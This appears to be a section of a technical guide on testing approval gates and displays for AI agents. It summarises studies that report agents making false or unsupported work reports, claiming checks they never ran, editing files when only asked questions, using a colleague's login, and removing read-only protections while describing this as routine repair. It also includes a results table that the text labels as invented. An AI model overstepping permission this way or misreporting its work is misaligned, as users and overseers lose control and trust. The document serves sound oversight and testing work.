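Deng and colleagues examined 100 public workflows for n8n, a tool for automating office tasks, and could fairly compare approval with refusal in 59 of them. Four carried out the protected action after a person clicked "Reject". Three did not check the person's answer. The fourth followed its route for rejected requests but then recorded the status as "Approved". All four would have passed an inspection that only confirmed that an approval step existed. The researchers chose workflows whose approval steps were easy to interpret, so four in 59 isn't an estimate of how common the fault is.

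For the preview check, the team should take its record of outside effects from the test network and file system, because the product's own log may omit the call that causes the problem. If the product deliberately fetches information during a preview, the team should list those requests beforehand and treat any others as failures.

### Changes between approval and action

Teams testing edits can easily overlook the case in which the user removes something, which matters because the software may still hold the old approval. Deng and colleagues tested this with Agno, a library for building agents. They approved a bank transfer, then withdrew it and approved a different one. In all four runs with each of three language models, the first transfer went through before the software had processed the new instruction.

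The facts behind an approval can also change while the plan stays the same. In another of their tests, the user approved a transfer on condition that the account kept a certain reserve. A second payment used up the reserve, and the software made the transfer anyway. *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that GitHub's branch protection ties an approval to the exact code changes but not to the evidence the reviewer saw or the policy in force. A team should therefore decide which changes ought to cancel the approval, then change the plan, the evidence and the policy one at a time.

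The restart check starts by testing whether other actions run during the pause. Five of the six libraries that Khan tested can ask for approval before an action. In all five, another action in the same step still ran while the agent was waiting. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows for one of them, LangGraph, all 577 actions that shared a step with the approval request ran during the pause, and none of the 694 scheduled for later did. A display that said "Run paused" would have been wrong, though "Deletion waiting for approval" could have been accurate.

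After a restart, the software may repeat work or lose it. Khan found that LangGraph ran an action again if it came before the approval request in the same step, while three other libraries kept a record of finished work and didn't repeat it. Lost work is harder to notice. Deng and colleagues found that in certain parallel workflows, the CrewAI library recorded the user's approval but never ran the action in 336 of 672 cases. It respected all 672 refusals, so a team that tested only refusals would have missed the fault. The team should also restore an earlier save, as Kodathala and colleagues did in their audit of ten runtimes, and confirm that an approval that has already been used can't be used again.

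For the expiry check, the team can move the test system's clock forward instead of waiting. Deciding how long an approval should last is harder. *Approved Too Late* (2026) proposes estimating how long an approval will remain valid as conditions change, and using a safe fallback action if the delay exceeds that estimate. An approval to delete folders that only one person uses could reasonably last longer than one for folders that a whole department edits.

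A team should also withdraw a permission while the product is running, then try the action both before and after a restart. *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes software that relied on a saved member list with no expiry while it was running, and checked members' current status only after a restart.

### The display's account of finished work

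The last check will often reveal differences if the display repeats what the agent says. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 work reports with the records of the work and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In one case from the paper's wider collection, an agent announced that a new version of a program was "deployed and healthy", but the health check that had passed was for the previous version.

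Asking the agent to check its own work doesn't solve this. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) examined 45 failed runs, 35 of which ended with a final report. In all 35 reports, the agent claimed to have verified every requirement.

The team should also make a stand-in tool report success without doing anything. In one such test in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026), an agent tried to return a purchase, received a false success message and stopped without looking at the order. Across all the altered tasks, four of the six agents that worked from page text declared almost every run complete, although 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. If the delete tool falsely reports success, the display should show "Tool reported success, not yet confirmed" until the separate listing shows that the folders are still there.

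### A verifier that checks the application

Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, automate this comparison for agents that click and type in ordinary applications. Their system, TaskVM, keeps three sets of facts: what the user wants to change (D), what must stay the same (K), and what the applications currently show (O). A separate verifier takes fresh screenshots and has no access to the agent's reasoning. It accepts the task as complete only if

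O ⊨ D and O ⊨ K,

where ⊨ means "satisfies". For the storage task, D might be that the 12 folders are in the archive, and K that the other 28 remain in place. An agent that moved all 40 would satisfy D but not K. The verifier also looks for evidence that the agent made the change, so the agent can't take credit for folders that somebody had already archived.

TaskVM met every condition in 21 of 36 tasks in a benchmark of simulated applications. The same language model did so in 18 tasks when it worked directly from screenshots, and in 17 when it wrote a plan first. TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long as the direct agent. A gap of three tasks is weak evidence that the verifier helps, and TaskVM differs from the other agents in more than its verifier. But the other agents often failed in ways that a verifier should catch, such as declaring a task complete before a web page had saved the change.

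The researchers also asked 37 people to supervise replayed runs with TaskVM and with a chat interface. People trusted TaskVM more (5.54 out of 7, compared with 4.36 for chat), but their own corrections were right at the end of the task in 18 of 35 scored cases with each interface. Higher trust in a display doesn't necessarily mean that people supervise better with it.

The agent and the verifier used the same language model, so both could misread a screen in the same way. Screenshots also show only what an application displays. A booking page may show a new date before the airline has processed the change. A team gets stronger evidence if it can query the file system or database directly, but it still needs the gate's log to check whether anyone had permitted the change.

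### Looking for agents that exceed their permission

Scripted checks can't show how often a real agent would attempt something the user hasn't allowed. Lim and Neo (2026) developed a way to measure this in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They cut off a recorded session of real work between a developer and a coding agent partway through, then let the agent under test continue. A second model, the auditor, plays the user and writes the results of the agent's tool calls, steering the session towards a chosen situation. A judge model then scores only what the agent did after the cut.

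They ran 900 audits, covering three models, three situations and 100 sessions:

| Situation | What counts as exceeding permission | How often it happened, by model |
|---|---|---|
| The user only asks questions | Creating, editing or deleting a file | 6% to 31% |
| The agent's login fails, and a colleague's is in a nearby file | Using the colleague's login | 1% to 6% |
| A file the agent needs to edit is read-only | Removing or getting around the protection | 87% to 94% |

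In the first situation, which most resembles one where a user is still discussing a plan, Kimi K3 changed files in 31% of audits, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15% and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6%.

The high figures for read-only files are harder to interpret, since an agent could reasonably take the error for a fault to fix. Lim and Neo therefore repeated those audits with a written project rule against changing such files. Two models no longer got around the protection at all, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100 audits. In one audit without the rule, GPT-5.6 Terra recognised the lock as deliberate and removed it, while describing each step as a routine repair. A display based on the agent's description would have hidden the removal of a safeguard.

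Continuing from real sessions seems to make the audits convincing. When a judge model compared transcripts with other real sessions, it picked the continued ones as more realistic 42% of the time and the original sessions 43% of the time. It picked audits that a model had invented from scratch 29% of the time. This comparison used only ten source sessions.

The method has other weaknesses. The auditor and judge were the same model, from the same family as one of the models under test. Some agents never came across the colleague's login, so the low rate in that row partly reflects a lack of opportunity. A person who reviewed ten verdicts from the question-only audits disagreed with three, all involving edits to comments or documentation. A model wrote the tool results, so the audits measure what agents attempt but not what a gate would stop.

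A team could adapt the method by cutting off its own sessions when a plan appears and having the user ask, "Why these 12 folders?" Any tool call that then changed something would exceed the user's permission.

### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose the team runs 300 trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that chance to 5% gives

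(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

If a product passes all 300 trials, the team can rule out failure rates above about 1% at 95% confidence, but not lower ones. A product that fails about 1% of the time would pass all 300 trials about once in 20 attempts. If the product handles 10,000 deletions a month, a 1% rate would mean 100 failures a month. The limit is roughly 3/*n*, where *n* is the number of trials run without a failure, so ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 such trials.

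Deng and colleagues saw no forbidden effects in 100 refusals for each of their three models. Their upper limit is 3.7%, rather than the 3% this approximation gives, because they used a more cautious formula.

The trials also have to be independent. Running one script 300 times against a gate that always responds the same way is closer to one trial than to 300. Similarly, the 672 CrewAI approvals came from only 42 original proposals. When testing a gate, varying the tools, timing and order of events is usually better than repeating the same case.

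### A test with people

For the test with people, the team prepares a set of plans and puts a known flaw in a few of them, such as deleting a folder the user asked to keep. It randomly assigns each person to one display and keeps the plans, instructions and permissions the same for everyone. Approving a plan triggers no real action.

The following results are invented. Each display has 100 reviewers, and each reviewer judges 18 sound plans and two flawed ones.

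| Display | Flawed plans approved | Sound plans approved | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading drawing | 120 of 200 (60%) | 1,710 of 1,800 (95%) | 35 points |
| Corrected drawing | 80 of 200 (40%) | 1,674 of 1,800 (93%) | 53 points |
| Red warning on every step | 40 of 200 (20%) | 900 of 1,800 (50%) | 30 points |

The red warnings made people refuse half of the sound plans, and people told sound plans from flawed ones less well than with the misleading drawing. A team that looked only at flawed plans would miss this and choose the warnings. By that measure, a reviewer who refused everything would score even better. For this reason, Hossain and colleagues measured approval of both sound and flawed plans in their study of 80 volunteers.

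The corrected drawing reduced unsafe approvals by 20 points compared with the misleading one. If all the decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 10 to 30 points. But decisions by the same person tend to be alike. If each person judges *m* flawed plans and the correlation between their decisions is ρ, then 200 decisions provide about as much information as

200 / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

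independent ones. With *m* = 2 and ρ = 0.5, that is 133, and the interval widens to 8 to 32 points. If 20 people had each judged ten flawed plans instead, the 200 decisions would be worth only 36, and the interval would run from −3 to 43. The same percentages would then be compatible with no improvement, so it is better to recruit more people than to ask each person for more decisions.

After each plan, the team should also ask whether the system will carry it out without asking again.

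### Long use, rare tasks and time pressure

People may use an approval screen for months, but a test session lasts minutes. Sessions in the 80-person study took about 20 minutes, and the continuation audits ran for at most three exchanges after the cut. Unsafe requests were also probably far more common in the study than in everyday use. Even the invented test, where one plan in ten is flawed, probably has a higher rate of flawed plans than most reviewers would see at work.

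Random trials are also likely to miss rare problems. A fault that affects one task in 10,000 has only about a 3% chance of appearing in 300 trials. The team can add unusual cases, such as a plan with 2,000 folders, but only the ones it thinks of.

Time pressure affects reviewers as well as agents. Deng and colleagues tested agents under pressures such as an urgent shipment, and the agents obeyed all 72 refusals. Their result doesn't show how a person would judge 20 waiting requests just before a deadline. A team could add a time limit to its test of human reviewers, although a limit with no real consequences would probably have less effect than a genuine deadline.

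The team can collect some of this evidence only after release. It could record how quickly reviewers answer and occasionally insert a flawed but harmless request, provided reviewers know that it does this. If reviewers caught fewer of these requests over time, they would probably be reading less carefully.
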